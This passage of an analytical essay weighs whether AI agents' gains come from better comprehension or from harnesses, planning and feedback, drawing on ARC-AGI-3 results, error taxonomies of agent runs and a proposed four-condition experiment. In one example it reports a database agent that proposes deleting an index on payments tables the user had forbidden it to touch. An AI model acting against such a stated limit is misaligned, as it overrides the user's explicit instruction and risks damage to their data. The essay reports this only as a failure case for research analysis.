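The model was the same in both cases, so better comprehension from training can't explain the difference. More reasoning doesn't explain it either. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Where Astra solved the same game at the same reasoning setting in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Presumably the model had been using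 tokens in the Standard harness to rediscover what it had already worked out.

An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, benefited in the same way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in the higher scores, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra supports the main point.

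A defender of the comprehension thesis could reply that a model which has forgotten the rules no longer understands the game, and that the adapter preserves its understanding. Whether this supports the thesis depends on what we count as the agent. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that an improvement can come from more computation, from a change in the trained model, or from access to the products of earlier work, so researchers must first decide what belongs to the system they are evaluating. Late in a game, the model with the adapter may well understand the game better than the model with the Standard harness does, but the model itself hasn't become any better at understanding.

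Measuring what a better model adds requires keeping the harness fixed. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW admits that its launch coverage, like much of what spread elsewhere, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixed a change of model with a change of harness. The 55-point gain within the Standard harness is some of the best evidence for the broad thesis, because a player can't do well without working out what the moves do. ARC Prize also observed Astra turning games into compact logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to keep track of them. But the score also depends on sensible exploration and efficient plans. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, which would be hard to achieve through comprehension alone.

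### Where agents' runs go wrong

If comprehension were still the main limit on agents, many failed runs should begin with a misreading. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs of agents on software repairs, terminal tasks and scientific data analysis. Human annotators marked where each run first went wrong. A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs, which had a label for every step, into ten families.

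Action mistakes, such as giving invalid commands or repeating something that had already failed, made up 45.1% of the total. Planning mistakes made up 24.0% and reasoning mistakes 10.8%. Perception mistakes, which include misreading a clear result or ignoring an error message, made up only 1.5%. "Misread the goal" is one of eleven types of reasoning mistake, so it can't account for more than 10.8% of the total.

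Counting every mistake equally makes early misreadings look less important than they are, because one wrong belief can lead to a dozen failed commands. Reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes, compared with 35% of all mistakes. Actions accounted for 24% of first mistakes, compared with 45% of all mistakes.

The categories also don't cleanly separate comprehension from the other explanations. The reasoning family includes false assumptions about the code and failures to use evidence the agent had already gathered. A defender of the broad thesis would call these failures to understand the code, while others would call them bad inferences. Two judging models agreed reasonably well on the family of a mistake (0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but much less on its exact type (0.30), so precise figures for "misread the goal" would be unreliable.

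One planned category, guessing at an ambiguous instruction instead of asking, had no cases. Agents often guessed when Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed the details from bug reports, so this category was probably empty because the tasks were clear.

These runs also show that the formula for success is too simple. In software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Errors may cluster partly because some tasks are hard throughout, but the planted mistakes in the running totals show that one error can cause another.

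The formula also assumes that a single error is fatal, but software agents solved the task in roughly three quarters of the runs in which they made a mistake. Agents on terminal tasks succeeded in under a fifth of such runs. Noticing the mistake made almost no difference in either group. Rahman and colleagues credit the software agents' recovery to failing tests and error messages, which give an agent something definite to correct. This supports better feedback as an explanation of progress, although an agent has to interpret it correctly to benefit.

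Rahman and colleagues also raised success without changing the agent. They trained Scout, a model with only 4 billion parameters, to find mistakes in the records of runs, then used it to choose among an agent's attempts. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of terminal tasks, and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified. This counts as a better harness, but Scout has to read and judge what happened in each run, so part of the gain came from Scout's comprehension.

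In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how failures change as tasks get longer. They extended tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, keeping the shorter tasks in each longer set. Success fell sharply beyond a certain length. One of their seven categories of failure covers instructions, but planning errors and forgetting became dominant in long tasks.

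In one example, a user tells a database agent never to touch the payments tables. Much later, the agent proposes deleting an index on those tables, although the instruction is still in its context. The agent stopped applying the instruction, and nothing suggests that it had misread it, so a better first reading wouldn't have helped.

Other examples are harder to classify. A robot told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl puts it in one of the same colour. Wang, Bai and colleagues list nearly the same mistake under both misunderstood instructions and false assumptions. They allow a failure to belong to several categories. They also checked their automatic judge against people on only 40 runs. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) also allows a plan to have several errors, but it separates misunderstanding the goal from violating a constraint and from misunderstanding a tool. A defender of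 the broad thesis would still want to count misunderstood tools as failures of comprehension.

### Whether misread intent is now the bottleneck

Some researchers think that misunderstanding between people and agents is becoming the main problem in coding. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue in *Position* that agents can now usually produce plausible code, so their usefulness depends increasingly on whether people can communicate with them, steer them and check their work. They describe a "clarification spiral" in which an agent starts work on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and explains more, and the agent misunderstands something else.

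They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence that misread intent is the main difficulty is thin. The studies they cite on misunderstood intent date from 2022 and 2023, before current agents. Other evidence they offer is about checking the output. Even successful repairs tend to be longer than the ones people wrote, and nearly half of developers in one survey didn't trust the output of AI tools. They also say researchers lack the open conversation records needed to measure how well agents and users understand each other.

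Even if they are right, today's bottleneck may be the ability that has improved least rather than the one that drove progress. In the invented example, the older agent fails 71% of the time, and misread requests account for 28% of those failures. If its steps become more reliable and nothing else changes, it fails 38% of the time, and misread requests account for 53% of the failures. Users would then see misunderstanding become the main problem, even though the agent misreads as many requests as before. The bottleneck claim is therefore a reason to work on comprehension, but it is also slight evidence against the idea that comprehension has improved the most.

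### A comparison that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the thesis by giving an older and a newer model the understanding they might lack and seeing how much of the gap between them disappears. Both models would use the same harness, with the same limits on steps and tokens, on real requests with hidden checks for restrictions such as an unchanged public interface. They would attempt each task under four conditions:

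1. the request as the user wrote it;
2. the request with an expert's statement of what the user wants;
3. the same, with an expert's summary of what each file and tool result says;
4. the same, with an expert's plan.

If S_old and S_new are the success rates in the first condition, and S′_old and S′_new are the rates with help, the share of the gain that the help accounts for is

$$1-\frac{\ln(S'_{\text{new}}/S'_{\text{old}})}{\ln(S_{\text{new}}/S_{\text{old}})}$$

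In the invented example, stating what the user wants would raise the two success rates to 36% and 78%, and the share would be 18%. If summaries of the results closed nearly all of the remaining gap, the broad thesis would be right. If the gap closed only when both models had a plan, planning would be the better explanation. If the gap remained under all four conditions, that would suggest that agents made errors in carrying out steps, or understood a restriction and ignored it.

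The researchers could repeat the comparison with an older harness and with different limits on reasoning. To see what reinforcement learning contributes, they would need versions of the same model from before and after that training. They would also need a condition that adds text to the prompt without clarifying anything, in case a longer prompt helps by itself.

Existing studies cover only parts of this question. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the knowledge, but their task required almost no interpretation. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared full bug reports with vague ones, but didn't use the difference to explain progress from older models to newer ones.

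The hardest part would be summarizing each result without telling the agent what to do. For the failed login test, "No account matches Ana@example.com" is a fair summary, but "The database stores addresses in lower case" gives away most of the repair. An agent that works out the second fact from the files has arguably understood the program, but it has arguably also done the reasoning that a rival explanation holds responsible for the progress. The experts' decision about how much to include in the summaries would therefore partly determine how much of the progress counts as comprehension.
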